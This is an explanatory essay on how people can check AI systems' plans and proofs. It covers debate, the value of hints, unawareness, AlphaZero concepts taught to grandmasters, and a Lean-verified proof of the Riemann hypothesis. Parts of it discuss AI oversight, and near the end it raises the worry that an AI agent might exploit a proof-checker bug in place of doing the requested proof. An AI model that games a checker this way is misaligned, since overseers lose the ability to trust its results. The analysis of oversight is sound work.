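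Suppose a chess system proposes a move and claims that it forces a win within 40 moves, whatever the opponent does. Showing one winning line proves little, because the opponent may play something else. A full demonstration needs an answer to every possible reply at every move. With 30 replies at each of 40 moves, there are 30^40 lines to check, or about 10^59, which would take about 4 × 10^42 years at a billion lines a second. The move itself takes only a few characters to write down, and a beginner might find it by luck, but a complete list of the answers would be too long to disclose.

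The figure of 10^59 is for checking every line separately. But many lines lead to the same position, which needs to be checked only once, and a player who knows that a king and queen beat a lone king can stop as soon as she reaches that ending. Such shortcuts may reduce the work enormously, but a player can't count on finding enough of them.

Questions about forced wins typically belong to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. (Strictly, this applies to families of games on larger and larger boards, with a limit on how long a game can last.) The computer can try lines of play one at a time and reuse the same memory for each. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it also contains questions whose answers have no short evidence that someone could read and check. One proposal for checking such claims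 without following every line of play is a structured debate between two AI systems.

The engineer's schedule can be easy to check, like the factorisation, or hard to check, like the forced win, depending on what she requires of it. If it only has to work from the present state of the grid, she can check it with one run of a good simulator. If it must also work when lines fail, she has more cases to consider. On a grid with 100 lines, there are 100 ways for one line to fail, 4,950 ways for two to fail, and about 10^30 combinations in total.

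### What a hint is worth

People pay for help with problems even when they already have all the data. Standard decision theory has trouble explaining this, because it values information by how much it changes the probabilities of the relevant events. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) gives the example of a secret number between 1 and 1,000, worth a million dollars to the person who learns it. The number is in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits does not change the probability of any secret number, so on the standard calculation those digits are worth nothing.

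But they reduce the combinations she has to try from 2^40, about a trillion, to 2^20, about a million. If she has time for only 2^20 attempts, her chance of opening the safe rises from about one in a million to certainty, and her expected gain rises from about one dollar to a million dollars.

To capture this, Halpern and Pass let the decision maker choose a program rather than an action, and let her payoff depend on how long the program runs as well as on what it outputs. The value of computational information is then:

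(expected payoff of the best program chosen with the hint) − (expected payoff of the best program chosen without it)

In another of their examples, a person gains $1,000 for correctly saying whether a given number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. The number determines the answer, so she has all the data she needs. Suppose primes and non-primes are equally likely, and the number is too long for her to test without a computer, which she doesn't have. Guessing earns $0 on average, so she passes. A fast and reliable test for primes would raise her payoff from $1 to $1,000, so it is worth $999 to her.

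A hint is worth less to someone who can do well without checking. For example, if the number is instead drawn at random from those below 2^40, only about one in 27 is prime. She can then make about $925 on average by saying "not prime" without looking, so the test is worth only about $75.

The schedule is worth 15 if sound and minus 50 if flawed, while the engineer's own plan is worth 10. Let q be her probability that the schedule is sound. If a hint let her check it perfectly with no further time or effort, she would expect 10 + 5q, the same as when she can telephone about the neighbour's line. Without the hint, she gets 10 by rejecting the schedule or expects 65q − 50 by accepting it. The hint is worth 2.5 when q is 0.5 and only 0.6 when q is 0.99. Its value is highest, at about 4.6, when q is 12/13, where she is indifferent between accepting and rejecting.

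If a full check would cost her more than this, she is better off deciding without one. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), Halpern and Pass make the same point with a smaller prize. A player earns $2 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and earns $1 for playing safe. Under traditional game theory, the best choice is to work out the answer however long the number is. But most people would play safe once the number was long enough, because the extra dollar wouldn't be worth the computation.

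Halpern and Pass use similar reasoning to explain why people stick with what they have. Samuelson and Zeckhauser observed that older Harvard professors, who already had a health plan, took up new options much less often than new colleagues did. Someone with a satisfactory plan can reasonably decide that studying the alternatives isn't worth the trouble. If the effort of getting started grows with the number of alternatives, a longer list makes her even more likely to keep her old plan. An engineer with a workable plan of her own might likewise leave a system's ten suggestions unread.

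A truthful informant can be worth nothing if getting the information takes too much computation. Halpern and Pass describe a person who wins 100 if she guesses a number between 1 and 100. Without help, she expects to win 1. If an informant answers seven yes-or-no questions, she can halve the range each time and be sure of winning, so the conversation is worth 99. Another informant sends her the product of two large primes and will reveal the winning number only if she factors the product. This conversation would also be worth 99 if computation cost nothing, but it is worth nothing if factoring costs her more than she stands to win.

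### Whether checking is easier than finding

Much of the hope for supervising capable AI systems depends on checking being generally easier than finding. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the examples of sudoku puzzles and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but anyone can quickly try out. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike concedes that people would struggle to evaluate a whole AI-written code base, since they are bad at finding bugs. But if a second system pointed out a possible bug, deciding whether it was real would be much easier than finding it.

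John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in 2022 that the claim that checking is easier than finding seems plausible because of a biased choice of examples. People who believe it are often thinking of problems in NP, which contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Those examples support only the claim that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is the problem of finding a computer program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

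A customer doesn't have to judge every possible program. She can ask for one that clearly stops and reject anything else. The engineer could likewise reject the schedule and ask for a plan she can follow. This protects her from flawed plans, but she loses 5 whenever the schedule was sound and was the only improvement available.

A better counterexample is a number with exactly two prime factors. Multiplying two large primes produces one immediately, but a person who receives only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two. If she also receives the primes, she needs only one multiplication and two primality tests, which are fast. So how hard an object is to check can depend on what the maker discloses along with it, and here the maker already has the missing evidence and can share it.

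In principle, checking an answer should never be harder than finding it, because anyone with a reliable method for answering a yes-or-no question can check a proposed answer by running the method and comparing the results. But this does little to help an overseer, who usually has neither the system's method nor its computing power.

Everyday experience seems to support the optimists. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often uncover a fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. Sceptics answer that nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything. Someone checking for a deliberately hidden flaw has to consider every place it might be, while the person hiding it needs only one.

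I think the two sides are largely talking about different claims.

An engineer who is told which line's failure would bring down the grid can check that flaw by simulating that one failure. There is often no similarly short way to show that a plan has no flaws, because that claim covers all 10^30 combinations. A second AI system that points out flaws therefore makes it easier to reject bad plans, as Leike expects. But if the engineer repairs each flaw and asks for another, she learns only that the system has stopped reporting flaws, and the plan may still have some.

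Comparing checking with finding can also distract from how much work checking takes, which is what matters to the engineer. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later post, Wentworth attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano the stronger view that checking is generally easy, which would make delegation workable almost everywhere. Defenders of the weaker claim, that checking is easier than finding, reply that a hidden defect in a refrigerator is no reason to stop buying refrigerators unless the buyer could more easily build a better one. That test is fair for a buyer who must either buy or build, but the engineer can fall back on a plan of her own. If finding the schedule takes 10^15 operations, checking it takes 10^10 and she can manage 10^6, then checking is 100,000 times easier than finding and she still can't do it.

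### Whether unawareness is only unfinished reasoning

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, argues that unawareness is an ordinary failure to compute. The paper considers people who want to do as much good as possible and worry about consequences they have not thought of. Suppose someone knows that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days in factory farms per calorie. A friend points out that a campaign against beef could therefore increase the days animals spend there. The friend has supplied no new evidence, so an ideal reasoner would have nothing to revise. Real people do change their minds on hearing such arguments, and West thinks they are right to, because they have learned the result of a computation they had not done.

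West then sets a limit on how likely further thought is to reverse a decision. Let v be a person's current estimate of how much better action A is than action B. West assumes that she cannot predict in which direction further thought will move v, since if she could, she should move it already. Let R be the total squared movement she expects. Because the movements are unpredictable in direction, R is also the variance of her final estimate around v. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result about how often a quantity falls far below its average, then gives:

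P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

If v = 3 and R = 1, the chance of a reversal is at most 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If v = 3 and R = 9, it is at most 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. These limits hold for any distribution with that variance, so the true chance may be much lower. If her final estimate followed a bell curve, the chances would be about 0.1% and 16%. To lower the limit to 5% with v = 3, she would have to keep thinking until R fell below about 0.47.

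She also needs a value for R. West proposes inferring it from how much her estimate has moved so far, which assumes that people tend to think of the largest considerations first. For example, someone choosing between two research projects starts with how useful the results would be and only much later asks which project her friend Bob finds cooler. West admits that Bob might become an influential politician, which would make his opinion the most important consideration. She would then have misjudged how much his opinion mattered, but she would still have thought of the considerations in the order of importance she believed they had.

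Chess programs already work in a similar way. In West's example, the program Stockfish changes its preferred move on the 16th round of its search, so it keeps searching. It changes back on the 18th round and stops on the 20th, when its choice has stayed the same for three rounds.

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) instead attributes the problem to people conceiving of the future in coarse categories, such as "a misaligned superintelligence takes over", that each cover outcomes of very different value. Suppose one detailed version of a category is worth 0 and another is worth 10. If weighting them 80% and 20% is as defensible as weighting them 20% and 80%, the category could be worth 2 or 8. DiGiovanni counts one strategy as better than another only if it has a higher value under every defensible weighting, so a strategy that leads to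 this category cannot be ranked against one worth 5.

DiGiovanni argues that dividing the categories more finely does not remove the problem, because their number grows exponentially. Twenty yes-or-no features already produce more than a million categories, and each still needs a value. A catch-all category also covers everything nobody has thought of, and the possibilities people do think of are a poor guide to it. People biased towards action, for example, may think mostly of considerations that favour acting. DiGiovanni applies this to research on controlling AI systems. In this example, which uses admittedly invented figures, the research might lower the probability of a permanent AI takeover by 2 percentage points, or raise it by 1 if it made companies complacent.

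*Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, separates the conceptual premise from the empirical one. The conceptual premise is that if our understanding of two actions is coarse enough, we have no grounds to expect either to be better or the two to be equal. The empirical premise is that unawareness puts us in that position. West's proposal mainly challenges the empirical premise, because a person whose estimates have settled would have some grounds for ranking the actions.

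Two readers questioned the chess analogy in comments on West's post. Jim Buhler asked what would happen if a player did not know where the opponent's pieces were. West replied that the inequality would still apply, but that the analogy would be weaker if Stockfish's rule worked only with finely tuned settings. Pedro Afonso objected that chess programs estimate positions well because they have trained on many games, and that they can fail badly in unfamiliar positions. West answered that the inequality requires no assumption about familiarity, but conceded that the estimate of R does.

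That concession matters for the engineer, whose view that her own plan is best may have been stable for an hour before anyone mentions the neighbouring grid. She would estimate a small R and stop thinking, and a single remark would then reverse her decision. The inequality is sound, but a stable estimate may mean only that her search has stopped turning up anything new. West also accepts that the bound need not be small, and that it covers only reasoning from information a person already has, so it doesn't protect the engineer against a physical effect she has never heard of.

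In theory, unawareness and limited reasoning can also occur separately. The agents in *A partial-state space model of unawareness* lack some concepts but reason perfectly with the ones they have, so more computing time would not help them. A person asked whether a long number is prime has every concept she needs and lacks only the time. So unawareness is not, by definition, a failure to compute. West could still be right about most real cases, including the forgotten neighbour, since the engineer knew about the connecting line but didn't think of it.

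Even then, it would matter which computation she hadn't done. Telling her about the neighbour or the schedule gives her the result of a search, but for the schedule she needs the result of an evaluation.

*Unawareness of Theorems*, a 2013 paper by the economist Spyros Galanis, describes an intermediate case. In this version of the Sherlock Holmes story, Watson is already wondering whether there was an intruder, but he has not thought about the dog, so he is unaware of the theorem that no barking means no intruder. When Holmes mentions the dog, Watson recalls that it was silent, sees the connection and concludes that there was no intruder.

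Watson's difficulty was one of judgement, since he had the question in front of him and could not settle it. Yet a few words were enough to help him, because he had little reasoning left to do. By Halpern and Pass's measure, reminding an engineer of one fact about her own grid could likewise be worth as much to her as a complete check.

Galanis also concludes that people can reason without logical error and still misjudge what others know. Watson considers every way he can think of that Holmes might have found out about an intruder, such as asking a police officer, and correctly rules each one out. He concludes that Holmes does not know either, but Holmes found out by using a theorem that Watson has never considered. An overseer could make the same mistake by rejecting an AI system's sound plan on the grounds that the system could not have known it would work.

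## Options that rest on unknown facts or missing concepts

A faster computer would let the engineer check the 40,000-step schedule, but it would not help her with the plan that relies on a physical effect she has never heard of. People sometimes call such options alien, a word that covers two situations. The overseer may lack background knowledge that she could be taught, or she may be unable to acquire the necessary concept however good the teaching. Philosophers call the second condition cognitive closure, and they disagree about whether it affects humans.

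### What the medieval observer lacks

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a system cognitively uncontainable in a domain if it can do things in that domain that people did not think of, as with the forgotten neighbour. The system is strongly cognitively uncontainable if people also don't know all the rules of the domain and might not recognise its solution even when told in advance. The eleventh-century observer with his sketch of an air conditioner is in this position, though according to Arbital he could have understood why running river water over nearby surfaces would cool a house.

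Suppose the sketch is complete. It shows a sealed loop of fluid-filled metal pipe that runs through the house and out again. A compressor squeezes the fluid on its way out, and a narrow valve lets it expand on its way back in. With the right materials, the observer could copy every part, but he would have no reason to expect the machine to cool the room.

He needs to know that a liquid absorbs heat when it boils and releases it when it condenses, and that its boiling point rises with the pressure. One common refrigerant boils at about 5°C under 3.5 atmospheres and at about 50°C under 13. The machine keeps it at the lower pressure indoors, where it boils and draws heat from a room at 30°C, and at the higher pressure outdoors, where it condenses and releases that heat into air at 40°C. If he doesn't know about the effect of pressure, the machine will seem to move heat from a cool place to a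 hot one, which he has never seen happen.

He might then see another sketch, identical except that the narrow valve is missing. This design would leave the room warm because the pressure would be nearly the same all round the loop. He would have no grounds for preferring either sketch, so his verdict would not depend on the merits of the design.

Lessons would change this. A teacher could show him that a wet cloth cools as it dries, and that driving a piston quickly into a closed tube heats the air enough to light tinder. After enough such lessons, he could point to the missing valve and explain why it matters. His case therefore lies between the forgotten neighbour, where a mention is enough, and the long schedule, where lessons would not help.

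Arbital's example doesn't let him switch the machine on to see what it does. A trial would convince him that the room gets cooler without teaching him why, but it would reveal only the effects he was looking for. Many twentieth-century refrigerators and air conditioners used chlorofluorocarbons, which had worked reliably as coolants for about four decades when chemists worked out in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer.

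### Teaching the engineer

The physical effect in the engineer's third plan might be in a textbook she has never read. A colleague could then explain it to her, and she would have good reason, independent of the system, to believe him. But if only the system has discovered the effect, she would have to learn about it from the system. If she accepted that explanation without testing it, she would still be trusting the system, but about physics instead of about the plan. To check the effect, she would need an experiment that would turn out differently if the effect did not exist, and that she could run without endangering the grid.

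Learning the physics may not be worth the effort for a single plan. If she thinks the plan is equally likely to be sound or flawed, being able to judge it is worth 2.5 to her, by the same calculation as for the schedule hint. If a course takes time and effort she values at 30, she would have to judge twelve such plans to make up for it. She can use the same physics each time, whereas simulating one schedule tells her little about the next. This is a reason to train overseers in advance, as long as somebody can predict which facts they will need.

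Even without the lesson, she can reject some plans. If a plan requires 5 gigawatts from plants that can generate only 3, and includes no other source, she knows that something is wrong, just as a physicist can dismiss a perpetual-motion machine without studying the drawings. She can use general laws such as conservation of energy to rule out a plan, but not to confirm that it is sound.

How often she will face such a gap depends on the domain. According to Arbital, strong uncontainability should arise mainly in rich domains, such as human psychology, which are more likely to have rules people don't know. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because a person can explore the whole game. The physics of power flow is well understood, so an engineer will probably meet many more plans that are too long to check than plans based on new physics. The people who run a grid, trade on it or attack it are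 harder to predict, and a plan that depends on influencing them could rest on facts that no engineer knows.

### The argument that some concepts are closed to people

A chimpanzee might learn that pressing a switch on the air conditioner cools the room, but as far as anyone knows, no amount of teaching would get it to understand how boiling points depend on pressure. If so, the chimpanzee is cognitively closed to the idea, whereas the medieval observer could be taught it.

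In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn defined a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, explain that the obstacle must lie in the mind. Regions beyond the edge of the visible universe do not count, because no observer in our position could see them. The obstacle must also hold in principle, so a lack of time or interest is not enough. Noam Chomsky similarly separates problems, which people could solve in principle, from mysteries, which they could not. Jerry Fodor called the condition epistemic boundedness.

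The argument that humans are closed to some useful concepts has four premises:

1. The human brain is an evolved organ with particular abilities and limits, and it evolved to deal with survival and reproduction rather than the fundamental nature of the universe.
2. Other species are closed to some truths. A dog, for instance, cannot grasp the properties of electrons.
3. Humans differ from other animals only in degree, so they probably have limits of the same kind.
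4. Some of the truths beyond those limits would be useful, and another kind of mind could act on them.

Chomsky, Fodor and McGinn defend versions of the first three, but only the fourth makes closure a problem for an overseer. McGinn's examples include free will, the self and how consciousness arises from the brain. They do little to support the fourth, because solving them all would not make a system any better at restoring a power grid.

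Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, strengthens the case for the earlier premises. Brain tissue uses far more energy for its weight than almost any other organ, so Wolpert expects natural selection to have given humans little more intelligence than they needed to survive on the African savannah. If a complete science requires an ability that was useless there and did not arise as a side effect of a useful one, then humans lack it. This conclusion depends on whether science requires any such ability, which is the point in dispute.

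Wolpert also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. No other species can understand all of our science. By Laplace's rule of succession, if all n cases observed so far have a property, the probability that the next case has it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With a billion species, the probability that there is also some science humans can't understand is about 99.9999999%. But the same calculation would make it almost certain that humans can't do long division, because no other species can.

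Wolpert also argues from the form of human mathematics. Like human language, it consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, including every statement and proof. He suspects that humans can't conceive of anything their language cannot express, which would explain why some writers think people are fortunate to have a language that can express all physical laws. An ant could likewise conclude that pheromone trails were enough to describe its world. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot even conceive of a question, and Wolpert asks whether there are ideas equally basic to understanding reality that humans will never be able to imagine. He accepts that his essay, being a string of English sentences, may be incomplete for the same reason.

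Even if this is right, it is less of a worry for someone overseeing an AI system. Present systems run on digital computers, so they compute only with finite strings of symbols. If such strings cannot express some part of reality, the system cannot represent it either, though the strings it uses may be far too long for a person to read.

### The argument from universality

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. His argument relies on the universality of computation. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and according to Deutsch it can also simulate any physical process, including another mind. A person can carry out the computer's steps with a pencil and enough paper. Deutsch concludes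 that other minds can differ from ours only in speed and memory, and that people can add to both with machines.

Critics can accept all this and still deny that carrying out the steps amounts to understanding. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. Someone who simulated an alien mind on paper might likewise reproduce its thoughts without having them. One reply is that understanding belongs to the man, rules and paper together. Even if that is true, the man would be a poor overseer because he doesn't know what his answers mean.

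What the steps describe also matters. Suppose the engineer works by hand through the AI system's own computation and ends up writing "the plan is sound". She has only copied the system's verdict, and she would have written the same words if it were wrong. Suppose instead that she works through the equations for the grid, including the new effect, and finds that no line is overloaded. A flawed plan would have given her different numbers, so her verdict depends on the plan. She may not feel that she understands the plan in either case, but she can use the second calculation to judge it if experiments have given her reason to believe the equations.

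Vlerick and Boudry draw a similar distinction. We are representationally closed to something if we cannot produce the true theory of it, which is what McGinn means by cognitive closure. We are psychologically closed to a theory if we cannot grasp it intuitively. Physicists may never be able to picture a particle in two places at once, but they can use Schrödinger's equation to describe how particles behave. Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn concludes the true theory of consciousness is out of reach because consciousness bewilders us, when bewilderment is at most evidence of psychological closure. Vlerick had already argued in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (2014) that closure does not follow from the brain's biological limits.

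People can also understand a false theory completely, as students can with Ptolemy's astronomy, which places the earth at the centre. An overseer should therefore be wary of treating the feeling that a plan makes sense as evidence that it will work. Vlerick and Boudry do not claim to have shown that humans are free of cognitive closure, only that McGinn has not shown that humans are subject to it.

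The argument from universality also assumes unlimited time. A neural network with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion operations for each word or part of a word it produces. At one operation a second, a person would need more than 6,000 years to follow them all, and in twenty minutes could follow only 1,200. If Deutsch is right, a concept that seems beyond us just takes a very long time to work through. That would help an institution that can spend ten years training its staff and building tools, but not the engineer, who has twenty minutes. She can't take a three-month physics course in that time either, so an ordinary gap in her background may leave her just as unable to judge the plan.

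It is hard to tell closure from a gap in understanding that nobody has yet managed to fill. An experiment that succeeds in teaching people a concept refutes closure for that concept, but a failed one can hardly establish it, since the teacher may have been poor or the course too short. By Vlerick and Boudry's standard, proving closure would require ruling out all possible future science.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

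AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself rather than from human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess knowledge that humans lack and tried to teach what they found to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines it rated lower. Each position along a line produces a long list of numbers inside the network, called activations. They treated a concept as a list of weights v on these numbers, and looked for the v with the smallest total size that satisfied:

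v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activations at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is those at the same step of a worse line. The preferred line therefore scores at least as high on the concept as the worse line at every step. The concept might be how active a player's pieces are. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Keeping the total size of the weights small tends to make most of them zero, which removes irrelevant information.

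The researchers concentrated on two layers of the network where AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than games between human grandmasters (8,269 compared with 7,857 in one layer, and 6,771 compared with 6,544 in the other). They also chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 61%. Their disagreement suggested that the position involved something AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

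Most of the candidate concepts were useless, already known or specific to one position, so the researchers filtered them. To test which were teachable, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They picked the latest version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. The student improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

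A novelty filter then kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games could. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

The 97.6% is not an estimate of how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond human understanding, because the student was a neural network and many of the rejected candidates were worthless anyway. But the grandmasters received only concepts that the student had already learned, so their success is weak evidence that people could learn the others.

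All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each received three or four concepts that the others did not, with four puzzles per concept at each of three stages. They first tried to solve a set of puzzles unaided. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, without names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

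| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One of the concepts involved provoking a small weakness and exploiting it much later. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

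Schut and colleagues point out that players already knew the separate elements of this plan, but the combination was new. So the lesson seems to have closed a background gap by extending concepts the grandmaster already had. The result is weaker evidence that people can acquire a concept unlike any they already have.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper suggests. Across the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But that standard error is too small to be consistent with the published counts. Even if the 13 changes were as similar as the totals permit, the usual formula gives about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. If the players had been equally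 likely to improve or get worse on each of the ten concepts where their scores changed, they would have improved on at least eight about one time in eighteen.

The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves. The researchers raise this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

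The grandmasters had to find AlphaZero's move, but an overseer needs the slightly different skill of judging whether a given move is good. A closer test would show players AlphaZero's move beside a tempting but inferior one and ask them to choose. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes another measure, in which a model teaches a superhuman chess concept in conversation, using examples and quizzes, and the learner then predicts whether the concept applies in new positions.

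### Other evidence on learning from machines

No published study appears to have repeated the grandmaster experiment with more players or a control group. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. This suggests that strong play can rely on representations unlike human ones, but it does not show whether people could learn them.

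*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with a simpler task. In it, 1,155 paid participants chose ten moves through a network of links worth between minus 50 and 400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach the most valuable links. Participants were divided into groups of five successive generations, and each later generation could watch players from the one before. In 15 all-human groups, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, which a learning algorithm found in under five minutes of training.

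In another 15 groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. People in the next generation learned the strategy in all 15 groups, and in nine of them it survived to the last generation. About 30% to 50% of the participants in each later generation could also describe it in words. Unlike the grandmaster study, this experiment had a control group, so it is good evidence that people can learn from a machine what they would almost never find for themselves.

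But "take losses early" uses only concepts everyone has, so the strategy is more like the forgotten neighbour than the air conditioner. The participants could also see each player's score before deciding whom to copy, and nearly 87% chose the highest scorer. An engineer with a new kind of plan has no such score until somebody has tried it.

Professional Go offers evidence from outside the laboratory. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fates of different parts of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Modern professionals keep more of these connected fights open at once, and their play has moved closer to that of strong programs. The trend peaked between 2016 and 2019 but began after 2008, well before DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated a top professional in 2016. Cerioli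 and colleagues link the early rise to the first programs based on tree search, but a historical record cannot rule out other causes. Professionals have not fully mastered the more complex style. They still make more errors as the fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low.

Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of a discovery that people have been unable to learn. Its predictions are better than human experts' predictions, but they have not yet given anyone a new intuition for how proteins fold. Biologists can still use them because a laboratory can measure a protein's shape and compare it with the prediction.

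## Proofs that machines can check and people cannot read

Like biologists with AlphaFold's predictions, mathematicians can check some proofs they cannot follow. They have a computer go through every step. In November 2026 they did this with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open since 1859.

### A complete proof with no readable paper

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) into another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other number where it is zero has a real part of exactly ½. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the distribution of the prime numbers is therefore never too far from what is expected.

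Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a computer language for writing proofs, and came without a paper for people to read. Alpöge first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

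At ten seconds a line, reading the code would take about 47,000 hours, or more than 23 years at 2,000 hours a year. By contrast, a person can check the Jacobian counterexample with a short calculation. Even so, Alpöge disclosed the proof in full, since anyone can download the code and look up any step. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the result: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

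Most of the length turned out to be unnecessary. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of 300,000. At the same pace, the shorter version would take about 211 hours to read, or roughly five weeks of work, and the longer one about 833 hours, or roughly five months.

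But someone could read every line and still not follow the argument. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Many readers would therefore lack the background to follow it, as well as having too much to read.

### How mathematicians accepted it within a day

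Checking a major proof usually takes months, but this one was quick to check because it is a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the kernel as the trusted part of the system and the proofs it checks as untrusted. It therefore makes no difference whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

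Buzzard had published four tests for such proofs eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He asked whether the Lean statement matches the theorem people have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Alpöge's proof passed all four tests and expressed "full confidence" in it.

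Buzzard illustrates a mismatched statement with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious Lean version uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, so it compiles but is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge used a statement that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

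Compiling this much code takes an unusually powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and got identical files.

Code can also compile and prove something other than the advertised result. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For the Riemann proof, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves this statement.

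The remaining risk was a fault in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean 4.33.1, the version in which Alpöge's proof compiles, accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different programmers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it had been asked for, though Breitner has not seen an agent do this unprompted. He wrote a checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound.

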